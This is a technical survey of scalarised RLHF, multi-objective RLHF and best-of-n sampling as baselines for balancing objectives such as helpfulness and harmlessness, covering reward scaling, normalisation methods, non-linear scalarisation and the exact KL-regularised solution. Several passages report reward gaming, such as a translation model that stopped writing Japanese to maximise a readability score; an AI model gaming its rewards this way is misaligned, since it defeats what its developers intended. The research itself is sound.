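# Scalarised RLHF and best-of-n sampling as baselines for combining several language model objectives

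## One model, several objectives and many possible weightings

Scalarised RLHF and best-of-n sampling are two standard ways of making a language model serve several objectives, such as being helpful and harmless. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns people's judgements of a model's answers into a score, then trains the model to give answers that score higher. Scalarised RLHF trains the model on a weighted sum of several scores. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, draws n answers to the same question and returns the one with the highest weighted sum. Both are simple, and researchers who propose a more sophisticated method usually compare it with one or both of them.

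A model's answers to a single question show why anyone would want weights. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, asked a model "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?" and varied the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model listed deer, ducks, geese, turkeys, elk, moose and bear, and called hunting a fun way to spend time outdoors. With the weight split evenly, apart from deer, it listed only birds and smaller game, and it told the user to check local laws and get the proper licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it declined to answer. That refusal would be useless to a hunter but might suit a homework site for children.

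A weighting w is a list of non-negative numbers, one for each objective, that sum to one. The even split above is w = (0.5, 0.5), and the refusal came at w = (1, 0), where the first number is the weight on harmlessness. With two objectives, the first number determines the second.

### The objective in ordinary RLHF

RLHF originally optimised a language model for a single score, and the versions for several objectives reuse its procedure. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides this procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preference data, typically by asking people which of two responses to a prompt is better, and fit a reward model to it. Finally, they optimise the language model by sampling responses and rating them with the reward model.

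A reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and gives a score r(x, y) for one objective. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual way to fit it, which assumes that the difference between two responses' scores determines how often people prefer one to the other. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response, and a lead of two points to 88%. Fitting the model means choosing its parameters to make these predicted chances match the recorded choices as well as possible.

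The last step then solves this problem:

maximise over π: E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here π is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. E is an average over prompts x from a training set and responses y that π produces. The reference model, π_ref, is the model from which training starts, usually one that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from the reference model. It is the average of the logarithm of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over the responses that π produces. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they diverge, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The positive number β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat.

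For illustration, suppose the reference model answers the hunting question 80% of the time and refuses 20% of the time, and a harmlessness reward model gives a refusal 1 point and an answer 0. A model that instead refuses 80% of the time raises its average reward from 0.2 to 0.8 and has a KL divergence of 0.83 nats from the reference. If β is 0.1, the penalty is only 0.083, so the change is well worth making. If β is 1, the penalty is 0.83, which exceeds the gain of 0.6.

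The problem also has an exact solution, which *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states as a theorem. Under the best π, each response's probability is its reference probability multiplied by exp(r(x, y)/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. In the hunting example, the best π refuses about 40% of the time when β is 1 and nearly always when β is 0.1. In practice nobody can compute the rescaling over every possible response, so developers approximate the solution by training.

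Developers include the penalty because a reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if they maximise the reward model's score alone, the language model may exploit the reward model's errors and produce high-scoring text that reads badly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* adds that the penalty keeps responses diverse and makes the optimisation problem well-posed.

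### Two reward models and the front between them

Helpfulness and harmlessness became the standard pair of objectives largely through *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The Anthropic team collected separate human comparisons for each objective. Some crowdworkers asked a model for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful of two responses, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. Reward models trained mainly on one quality scored much worse than chance on the other. A model with no information about harm would score near chance, so a helpfulness model that scored far below it must have regularly ranked the more harmful response higher.

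The two objectives do not always conflict, though. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both. The helpfulness models did best on standard helpfulness tests, but the harmlessness models did better on adversarial ones, which penalise responses that look helpful but are misleading or imprecise. Researchers therefore have to measure how much improving one objective worsens performance on the other, because it depends on the prompts and the reward models.

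Researchers evaluate a model by running it on many test prompts, averaging each reward model's scores, and plotting the averages as one point. For example, four imaginary models might have average helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (0.9, 0.2) for A, (0.6, 0.6) for B, (0.2, 0.9) for C and (0.5, 0.5) for D. B beats D on both objectives, so no sensible weighting would favour D. Moving between any two of A, B and C gains on one objective and loses on the other, so neither model in the pair is clearly better.

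*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines one model as dominating another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of achievable models that no other achievable model dominates. Switching from a model on the front to another achievable model can raise the average reward on one objective only by lowering it on another.

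The front in that definition depends on which models are achievable. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, point out that better data, a better starting model or better training settings could all push the front outward, so the true front is unknown in real applications and makes sense only relative to a training procedure. An experiment yields an empirical front, which consists of the undominated points among those that a method reached. If A, B, C and D were all the models someone had trained, the empirical front would be A, B and C. A fifth model at (0.7, 0.7) would dominate B and remove it from the empirical front.

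### One compromise or a range of models

A developer with two reward models might want to settle on one balance between the objectives and ship a single model, or to offer a range of models so that the hunter and the operator of the homework site each get one suited to them. Bai and colleagues took the first approach. They trained reward models on a mixture of both datasets and then trained an assistant against the mixed score, so the data mixture set the balance and every user got the same one.

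According to Hayes and colleagues, a method that produces one model is appropriate if the developer knows in advance how the user trades the objectives off and that trade-off will not change. If the trade-off is unknown or may change, the developer needs a coverage set, which is a collection with a best model for every trade-off a user might have. They give the example of a commuter who balances cost against speed differently on the day of an important meeting than on a normal day, so one fixed plan cannot suit both.

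Hayes and colleagues also object to engineers choosing the weights before training, because the engineers have to assume what the real decision-makers want and guess how the weights will change the model's behaviour. With a range of finished models, people can choose between outcomes they can inspect. This argument is convincing where users differ and can be trusted with the choice, but less so where a developer wants a minimum level of harmlessness for everybody, since a full range includes a model with no weight on harmlessness.

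A developer who wants a single compromise between the objectives needs only one training run at the right weighting, though a few others may help in finding it. The direct way to offer a range of compromises with RLHF is to choose a set of weightings and carry out a full training run for each, which is known as multi-objective RLHF, or MORLHF. The number of weightings then determines how many models users can choose from, and a user whose weighting falls between two of the trained ones has to use a neighbouring one. Rame and colleagues argue that the set has to be fine-grained, because small changes in the weighting can change the resulting model a great deal. A grid in steps of 0.1 has 11 weightings for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four.

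### The methods that compete with these baselines

Most of the newer methods try to offer the whole range without all those runs.

Rewarded Soups, from Rame and colleagues, trains one model per objective, all from the same starting point, and then averages their parameters according to the weighting. For an even split between two objectives, each parameter of the new model is the midpoint of the two trained values. This works only if rewards stay high when the trained models are averaged, which the paper treats as a working hypothesis and tests on each task.

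*Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes multi-objective decoding, which also trains one model per objective but combines the models' predictions instead of their parameters. Each model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The method raises each probability to the power of the weight of that model's objective, multiplies the results across models and picks the token with the largest product. All the models must be in memory together and share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens.

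In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) train a single model. They score the responses in a dataset with every reward model, write those scores into the prompts, and fine-tune the model to produce each response given its prompt and scores. When the model is used, a formula turns the user's weighting into target scores, which are added to the prompt. Lee and colleagues also train a single model, but they write the weighting itself into the prompt and use reinforcement learning.

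MODPO (Zhou et al.) extends direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without reinforcement learning. MODPO uses the pairs for one objective and adds a correction computed from the reward models for the others. In theory, it has the same optimum as MORLHF at each weighting. Each training run takes less compute, but every weighting still needs a separately trained model.

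The counts below include language models but not reward models. The last column assumes two objectives and a grid of 11 weightings.

| Method | Language models trained | Example |
|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | one per weighting | 11 |
| MODPO | one per weighting | 11 |
| Rewarded Soups | one per objective | 2 |
| Multi-objective decoding | one per objective | 2 |
| Rewards-in-Context | one in all | 1 |
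| Best-of-n on an existing model | none | 0 |

Best-of-n needs no further training for a new weighting because the weights are applied only when the reward models' scores are added up. However, it uses extra compute for every question a user asks.

### What a baseline is for

A baseline is the simple method that a new one must beat to be worth adopting, and the comparison is informative only if the baseline is implemented well. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found a case where it was not. Several papers on training models for mathematical reasoning had reported gains over the standard recipe of fine-tuning on worked examples followed by reinforcement learning. Two bugs in shared training code had weakened the fine-tuning stage, and the worse one left most of each batch of examples out of the update. The new methods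 ran on different software without the worse bug, so the error had inflated their apparent advantage. Fixing both bugs raised the fine-tuned model's average from 48.3 to 54.0 points. The full standard recipe then averaged 57.0 on mathematics benchmarks, against 53.2 for the best of the published new methods.

MORLHF can be too weak a baseline even when implemented correctly, because each extra weighting requires another training run and researchers limit how much training they do. It is still a common baseline. *MATO* (2026), which proposes a method that adjusts responses at the time of use, plots MORLHF, Rewards-in-Context and multi-objective decoding for comparison, with weights in steps of 0.2. Lee and colleagues call MORLHF an oracle under ideal conditions, since each run optimises exactly the weighting being tested. If training were perfect, no other model could do better on that run's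 own objective, including its penalty. When a method that uses less compute outperforms MORLHF, the reason may therefore be that the MORLHF runs were poorly trained or covered too few weightings.

The second of those questions is easy to misread because "preference" in these papers can mean either a person's choice between two responses or a weighting of the objectives. Zhou and colleagues use it both ways. When Yang and colleagues write that they use "5 preferences" for MORLHF, they mean five weightings, with 0, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1 on the first objective. The dataset in the same experiment has 160,000 prompts with responses that people had compared. A baseline "trained on a few preferences" in this sense uses few weightings but may use many human comparisons.

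## Combining the reward scores into one number

Both baselines start by turning each response's N reward scores into a single number. Linear scalarisation takes the weighted sum:

r_w(x, y) = w₁ r₁(x, y) + w₂ r₂(x, y) + … + w_N r_N(x, y)

The sum depends on the units of each score as well as on the weights, and reward models have no common unit. One might give log-odds between −10 and 10, another a probability, and a rule that checks formatting gives 0 or 1. Even two reward models fitted to human comparisons in the same way can differ in scale, because a model's scores spread out more the more consistently people agreed about which response was better.

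Adding a constant to one reward does not change how the responses rank, because it raises every response's sum by the same amount. Multiplying a reward by a constant has the same effect as multiplying its weight by that constant.

### Effective weights

Suppose that helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 4 across responses, harmlessness scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the developer gives each a weight of 0.5. Helpfulness then contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2 to the spread of the sum, and harmlessness contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Dividing each by their total of 2.25 gives effective weights of about 0.89 and 0.11, a ratio of eight to one rather than the even split the developer intended. A response one standard deviation worse than another on helpfulness would have to be eight standard deviations better on harmlessness to get the same combined score.

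The developer can fix this by standardising each reward, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Both rewards then have a standard deviation of 1, and their contributions and effective weights are all 0.5. This is the same as using weights of 0.11 and 0.89 on the raw scores.

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved a version of this for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO draws several responses to each prompt and calculates each response's advantage, which is how many standard deviations its total reward lies above or below the group's average. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely. If the individual rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the advantage is its weighted standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. In the example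 above, the correlations are 0.99 for helpfulness and 0.12 for harmlessness.

In the same paper, Ichihara and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under GRPO, the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. One of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability. Average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, and a separate language model judged the trained model's translations better than the original model's only 36% of the time. When the researchers normalised each reward separately, that figure was 69%.

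### Putting the scores on a common scale

The simplest way to standardise is to run the reference model on a fixed set of prompts, compute each reward's mean and standard deviation once, and use those constants everywhere. A weighting then means the same thing in every training run and in best-of-n. The spread of each reward's scores still changes during training. Once a model refuses nearly every dangerous request, its harmlessness scores bunch together and harmlessness has less influence on the updates, even though the objective is the same.

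Standardising within each training batch keeps the rewards' influence equal as their spreads change, but it also changes the objective during training. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) show in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that training on the batch-standardised sum applies weights of w_k/σ_k to the raw rewards, where σ_k is the current standard deviation of reward k. Two MORLHF runs with different weightings will generally end up with different values of σ_k, so their weights on the raw rewards will differ by more than the developer intended. Standardising with fixed constants therefore seems the better default for a baseline.

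The spread of the combined score also matters, because it affects how heavy the KL penalty is relative to the reward. With two uncorrelated, standardised rewards, the weighted sum has a standard deviation of 1 when all the weight is on one reward but only 0.71 at an even split. At the same β, the penalty for moving away from the reference model is therefore heavier relative to the reward at the even split. Standardising the weighted sum as well removes this difference.

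Some developers squash the scores into a fixed range instead. *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts scores for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with outputs between 0 and 1, and adds the results with equal weights. This stops a single extreme score from dominating the total. However, some scores can still vary much less than others, and a score that nearly always falls between 0.9 and 1 has little influence.

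Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, use a different curve, the logarithm of the sigmoid, after subtracting the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. The reference was a stock refusal for harmlessness and the estimated 85th percentile of the supervised model's own answers for helpfulness. The transformed score is roughly linear below the reference and flattens above it, so slightly improving a very good answer adds almost nothing to the score.

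In their example, one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. The raw scores are log-odds and sum to 4.39 for both responses, so training on the raw sum favours neither. The transformed scores are log-probabilities, so adding them is equivalent to multiplying the chances, which gives 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second. Training at β = 1 then multiplies the first response's probability by a factor about 1.8 times as large as the second's. If the judgements on the two properties are independent, the transformed sum is the log-probability that a response beats the reference on both, which makes the method a non-linear scalarisation as much as a rescaling.

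Scores on a common scale can still differ in how trustworthy they are. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, combined an ordinary reward model with a weaker one that scored several attributes of each response. Best-of-n with the combination chose answers that a larger reward model rated lower than those chosen with the ordinary reward model alone. Standardising gives a noisy reward model as much influence as an accurate one with the same weight.

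### Normalising each reward's advantage before summing

GRPO normally adds the rewards and then normalises the total within each group of responses. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reverse the order. Their method, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation, has three steps:

1. For each reward, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation, which gives that reward's advantage A_k.
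2. Take the weighted sum w₁A₁ + … + w_N A_N.
3. Standardise these sums over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger.

Ichihara and colleagues had published the first step, with an unweighted sum, a few months earlier.

Liu and colleagues argue that adding the rewards before normalising them discards information. Suppose a prompt has two responses, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards. If one response scores 0 on both and the other scores 1 on only one, the totals are 0 and 1, and GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the better response scores 1 on both, the totals are 0 and 2, but GRPO's advantages are the same. GDPO's advantages, before the batch step, are ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second.

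They tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model has to write correctly formatted requests to outside software. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. They also tried the simpler change of removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but the model trained that way scored 0% on correct formatting.

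GDPO's advantage over GRPO has not held everywhere. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trained coding models on seven rewards. GDPO was within 0.2 points of GRPO on average at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and led by 1.6 points at 7 billion.

GDPO also changes the objective. Olaleye and colleagues show that, for each prompt, it divides each reward's weight by the standard deviation of that reward across the responses. Two responses that score 0.71 and 0.72 on a continuous reward get advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, the same as if they had scored 0 and 1. GRPO's single denominator also gives some prompts more influence than others, but it doesn't change the relative weights of the objectives.

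Separate normalisation can give different advantages to responses with equal weighted sums, which *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training image-captioning models, counts as a benefit. A user whose trade-offs match the weights would be indifferent between those responses, so the extra distinctions are useful only if the weighted sum only roughly reflects what the user wants. GDPO may well be the better training method for a product, but using it as a MORLHF baseline means training the model on one objective and evaluating it on another.

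Normalising does not guarantee that the weights control behaviour, either. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, and the rate clearly rose only at 0.25. Staying short is so much easier than answering correctly that the model learned it at nearly any weight. They got better control by giving the length reward only to correct answers. With GDPO and equal weights, that change raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

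### Rules that put safety first

Under a weighted sum, a high enough score on one reward makes up for a low score on another. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training caregiver agents, objects to GDPO for this reason. It argues that when safety is one of five summed rewards, a run that scores 8 for reaching its goal but breaks a safety rule could outrank a safe run that scores 5.

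Meta had avoided this trade-off in its 2023 chat models with a piecewise rule, which *Llama 2* (2023) sets out:

R = the safety score, if the prompt carries a safety tag or the safety score is below 0.15
R = the helpfulness score, otherwise

Meta scored a response on safety alone if it had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe responses, or if the response fell below the safety threshold. It then converted the combined score to log-odds and standardised it, partly to balance it against the KL penalty.

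With a threshold of 0.15, 89% of the responses the rule flagged on Meta's safety test set were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of the unsafe ones. On ordinary prompts, the rule can also rank a response it flags as unsafe above a safe but unhelpful one. A response with a safety score of 0.14 gets a combined score of 0.14, while a perfectly safe response with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets 0.05. *SafeSearch* (2025), on models that search the web, avoids this by giving every unsafe response a fixed negative score and every safe one its helpfulness score.

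Multiplying the scores is another way to stop a high score on one objective from making up for a low score on another. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) multiplies a safety score by a format score of 0 or 1, so a badly formatted response scores zero even if it is safe. None of these rules has a weight for the user to adjust, so they suit a developer who wants one model with a firm priority but cannot replace MORLHF when the aim is a range of compromises.

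### Worst case, Tchebycheff and constraints

The main non-linear alternatives apply more generally. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, model P averages 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.10 for harmlessness, and model Q averages 0.50 for both.

| Rule | P | Q | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.525 | 0.50 | P |
| Worst case: the lower of the two scores | 0.10 | 0.50 | Q |
| Tchebycheff: the larger weighted shortfall from (1, 1), equal weights; smaller is better | 0.45 | 0.25 | Q |
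| Constraint: highest helpfulness with harmlessness at least 0.4 | ruled out | 0.50 | Q |

A weighted sum with 0.6 on harmlessness would also choose Q, so what separates the rules is what the developer has to specify.

Worst-case, or max-min, scalarisation maximises the lowest score, so a gain on the best objective counts for nothing while another scores lower. *MPO* (2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF, which uses this rule, and MORLHF as two common ways to serve people with different preferences. Because the rule compares scores directly, the rewards need a common zero as well as a common spread, and adding a constant to one of them can now change the result.

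Tchebycheff scalarisation minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, which combines the best value attainable on each objective separately. If the Pareto front allows it, the weighted shortfalls are equal at the best solution, so weights of 0.8 and 0.2 make the shortfall on the first objective a quarter as large as on the second. In a weighted sum, the same weights make one unit of the first objective worth four units of the second. In theory, Tchebycheff scalarisation can also find compromises that a weighted sum misses.

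The maximum in the formula causes trouble in practice because only the worst objective affects each update. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026), a robotics paper, reports that fixed non-linear rules of this kind often make training noisy and unstable. Smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that solving the smooth problem once for each weighting recovers the whole front among policies that satisfy a set of safety constraints. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for multi-objective reinforcement learning, found the smooth version the most robust of the rules it tried on awkwardly shaped fronts. Nobody knows the ideal point in advance, so the benchmark estimates it during training.

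A constraint sets a floor. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) maximises one primary objective while keeping the others above chosen thresholds. The usual way to train under a constraint is to maximise

helpfulness + λ · (harmlessness − floor)

where the Lagrange multiplier λ rises while average harmlessness is below the floor and falls, never below zero, while it is above. At any moment this is a weighted sum: λ = 3 corresponds to weights of 0.25 and 0.75. The developer chooses the floor, and training finds the weights. However, a floor on the average still permits some very harmful responses if the others are harmless enough.

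Unlike a weighted sum, a non-linear rule can give different results depending on whether it is applied to each response or to the average scores. Suppose a model gives a response scoring (1, 0) half the time and one scoring (0, 1) the other half. Its average scores are (0.5, 0.5), so the minimum of the averages is 0.5. But the minimum score of each response is 0, so the average of the minimums is also 0. A paper that reports max-min training therefore has to state which calculation it used.

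### Whether the choice of rule matters

In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (MORLAIF), Williams (2024) had GPT-3.5-Turbo judge pairs of responses on 12 principles, such as factuality, toxicity and sycophancy, and trained one reward model per principle. Williams then compared seven scalarisation functions: a weighted sum, the minimum, a softened minimum, a low quantile, the median, the geometric mean, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement between the rewards. Every function produced a better model than a single reward model did, but the differences between the functions were "indistinguishable from noise".

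The result is weaker evidence than it seems that the choice of function makes little difference. Williams compared the functions by training GPT-2-medium, a small model from 2019, and asking GPT-4-Turbo which responses were better overall. An overall judgement of quality cannot show whether two functions balance the objectives differently. Some of the principles were also fairly strongly correlated, and when one response gets a higher reward on every principle, any function that increases with each reward will score that response higher.

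Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, found larger differences. They compared nine ways of combining objectives, including the weighted sum, a Lagrangian method and smooth Tchebycheff, by training models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the Lagrangian and Tchebycheff methods finished with about 44% accuracy, against 36% for the weighted sum, but their answers were three to four times as long as those from Lu and Jiang's own method. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the weighted sum was the only method whose accuracy fell substantially from its peak while another objective improved. The choice of method can matter when objectives compete, but how much depends on the model.

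### Failures and how they show in the logs

The combined reward can rise even when any of the failures below occurs, so developers need to log each raw reward separately, with its mean, standard deviation and correlations with the other rewards.

When one reward dominates, the combined curve follows that reward's curve while the others stay flat or fall. In an example from Hu and colleagues, one of three rewards has a larger scale and makes up 91% of the variance of the sum. Lu and Jiang recommend tracking each reward's covariance with the combined score among responses to the same prompt, because a small update improves a reward on average only if that covariance is positive. In one of their instruction-following runs, the covariance for helpfulness was negative on 42% of prompts, and helpfulness fell by 0.04 while constraint-following rose by 0.19. The check misses some failures, however.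 In their mathematics runs, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36 even though almost no covariances were negative.

A reward's average can also stay high while some responses get worse. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with GRPO, the average length reward stayed almost perfect after step 400, while the longest response in each batch grew sharply and correctness declined.

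Adding correlated rewards together counts the same quality more than once. If a developer weights harmlessness, helpfulness and level of detail equally, and the last two nearly always move together, whatever those two share gets two thirds of the weight. The developer can spot this in the logs, where the two curves rise and fall together and their correlation is close to 1. Olaleye and colleagues measured the overlap in a tool-calling task where several rewards were zero unless the answer was at least partly accurate. Covariance between rewards made up 34% of the variance of the standardised sum with two rewards, 49% with three and 57% with four.

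Correlation between rewards needs no correction if the weights apply to the rewards as measured, which is how MORLHF papers usually define the weighted objective. If the weights should apply only to what is distinctive about each reward, the developer can "whiten" the rewards, which means transforming them so that they are uncorrelated. When Olaleye and colleagues whitened three rewards, the training reward was 3.8% higher than with GDPO, but accuracy on new problems did not improve. Whitening can also give a reward a negative weight. With weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens to the lower-weighted reward once the correlation exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics task where the two rewards were nearly identical, the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13, so it is safer to drop or merge near-duplicate rewards than to whiten them.

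Discrete scores are hard to combine with continuous ones because their spread depends on how often the model succeeds. A pass-or-fail reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 when half the responses pass and 0.1 when 99% do. Standardising a batch of 100 responses with one failure puts that failure about ten standard deviations below the mean, where it can outweigh every continuous score. In a small group, it is more common for all the responses to pass or all to fail, and the reward then has no effect on that prompt. Hu and colleagues' coding task used a chain of pass-or-fail rewards, for valid syntax, successful compilation, running without errors and passing every test, alongside a continuous score for similarity to a reference program. Signs of these problems are a standard deviation that shrinks towards zero, a growing share of groups in which every response gets the same score, and occasional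 very large advantages.

Negatively correlated rewards can also produce large advantages. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that such rewards can nearly cancel when summed. GRPO then divides by a standard deviation close to zero, which magnifies noise. Logging each group's standard deviation for the sum and for each separate reward distinguishes this case from a rare failure on a pass-or-fail reward.

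## Training a model on the combined reward

MORLHF uses the combined score as the reward in an otherwise ordinary RLHF run. The prompts, reward models and reference model stay the same across weightings, and only w changes.

### One training run

The developer chooses w and β, makes a copy of the reference model to train, and repeats these steps until the penalised reward stops rising:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample one or more responses to each from the current model π.
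2. Score every response with every reward model.
3. Rescale the scores if necessary and take their weighted sum, r_w(x, y).
4. Subtract the KL penalty, β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). A response loses points if π now produces it more often than the reference model did, and gains points if π produces it less often.
5. Update π's parameters so that responses with higher penalised scores than expected become more likely and the others become less likely.

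Most developers carry out the last step with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or GRPO, which differ mainly in how they estimate the expected score. PPO trains an extra network, called a value model, to predict it. GRPO instead uses the average score of each response's group. Both limit how far one batch can change the model. They divide each token's new probability by its probability at the time of sampling, and stop encouraging further change once that ratio leaves a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2.

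The two algorithms also tend to apply the KL penalty in different places. PPO implementations usually subtract it from the reward, as in step 4. The version of GRPO that Lu and Jiang describe keeps the penalty as a separate term, so it divides the rewards, but not the penalty, by the group's standard deviation. If the standard deviation on a prompt is 0.5, GRPO with β = 0.04 penalises movement away from the reference model about as heavily as a run on unnormalised rewards with β = 0.02, so two MORLHF baselines with the same β can have quite different penalties.

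### A run for every weighting

To get a range of models, the developer repeats the run for each weighting, starting from the reference model every time. The reward models need training only once.

A training run can contribute more than one point to the empirical front. Zhou and colleagues trained MORLHF models for six weightings on a safety task and four on a question-answering task. They tested each model every 0.1 epochs and plotted only the results that were on a front.

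The runs at the ends of the range, such as w = (1, 0), are ordinary RLHF on one objective, and they can sharply lower the score on the other. In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from a fine-tuned Mistral-7B model that scored 2.3 for helpfulness and 1.8 for harmlessness. Training with PPO on helpfulness alone raised helpfulness to 9.5 and lowered harmlessness to −11.8, while training on safety alone lowered helpfulness to −7.2 and raised harmlessness to 13.1. The share of harmless responses was 69% for the starting model, 39% after training on helpfulness and 99% after training on safety.

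### The exact solution

The ideal result of a MORLHF run is the single-reward solution from the first section, with the weighted sum in place of the reward. To see why nothing can beat it, take a single prompt x, for which training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · [ r_w(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

where the sum runs over all possible responses. Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by an exponential and rescaling:

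π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r_w(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r_w = β log(π\* / π_ref) + β log Z. When this replaces r_w in J(π), the reference probabilities cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π\* )

The first term is the same for every model. The second is zero if π equals π\* and negative otherwise. So π\* is the only optimal model, and any other model scores lower on the objective by exactly β times its KL divergence from π\*.

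Zhou and colleagues built MODPO on this formula, and Shi and colleagues proved a version for a wider family of penalties. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same formula but replaces the fixed reference model with the current policy, so the formula describes one improvement step instead of the end of training.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A scores (1, 0) on the two objectives, B scores (0, 1), and C scores (0.7, 0.7). The reference model produces A and B with probability 0.4 each and C with probability 0.2, and β is 0.2.

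With equal weights, the combined rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. Dividing by β and taking exponentials gives 12.2, 12.2 and 33.1. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 4.87, 4.87 and 6.62, and dividing by their total of 16.37 gives the final probabilities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. The average reward on each objective is then 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.58. The same calculation for other weightings gives:

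| Weighting | Probabilities of A, B and C | Average rewards | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.54, 0.54 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.58, 0.58 | 0.11 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 0.68, 0.06, 0.26 | 0.86, 0.24 | 0.32 |
| (1, 0) | 0.89, 0.01, 0.10 | 0.96, 0.08 | 0.62 |

C is clearly the best response at equal weights, but the exact solution produces it only 40% of the time. This is because the reference model rarely produced C, and at this β, shifting more probability to C would increase the penalty by more than the reward.

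The exponential of a sum is a product, so the exact solution for any weighting is also a weighted product of the single-objective solutions. In the example, the solution for (1, 0) gives the responses probabilities of 0.894, 0.006 and 0.100, and the solution for (0, 1) swaps the first two. Multiplying the square roots of the two sets of probabilities and rescaling gives 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 again. Multi-objective decoding relies on this fact. At best, with two perfectly trained models, it could match the exact MORLHF solution at every weighting. In practice, Shi and colleagues pick one token at a time, which is an approximation.

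### What it means when MORLHF loses

An exact solution maximises the weighted reward minus the KL penalty, so no other method can score higher on that objective. But papers usually plot the average rewards without the penalty, and on those plots another method can easily look better.

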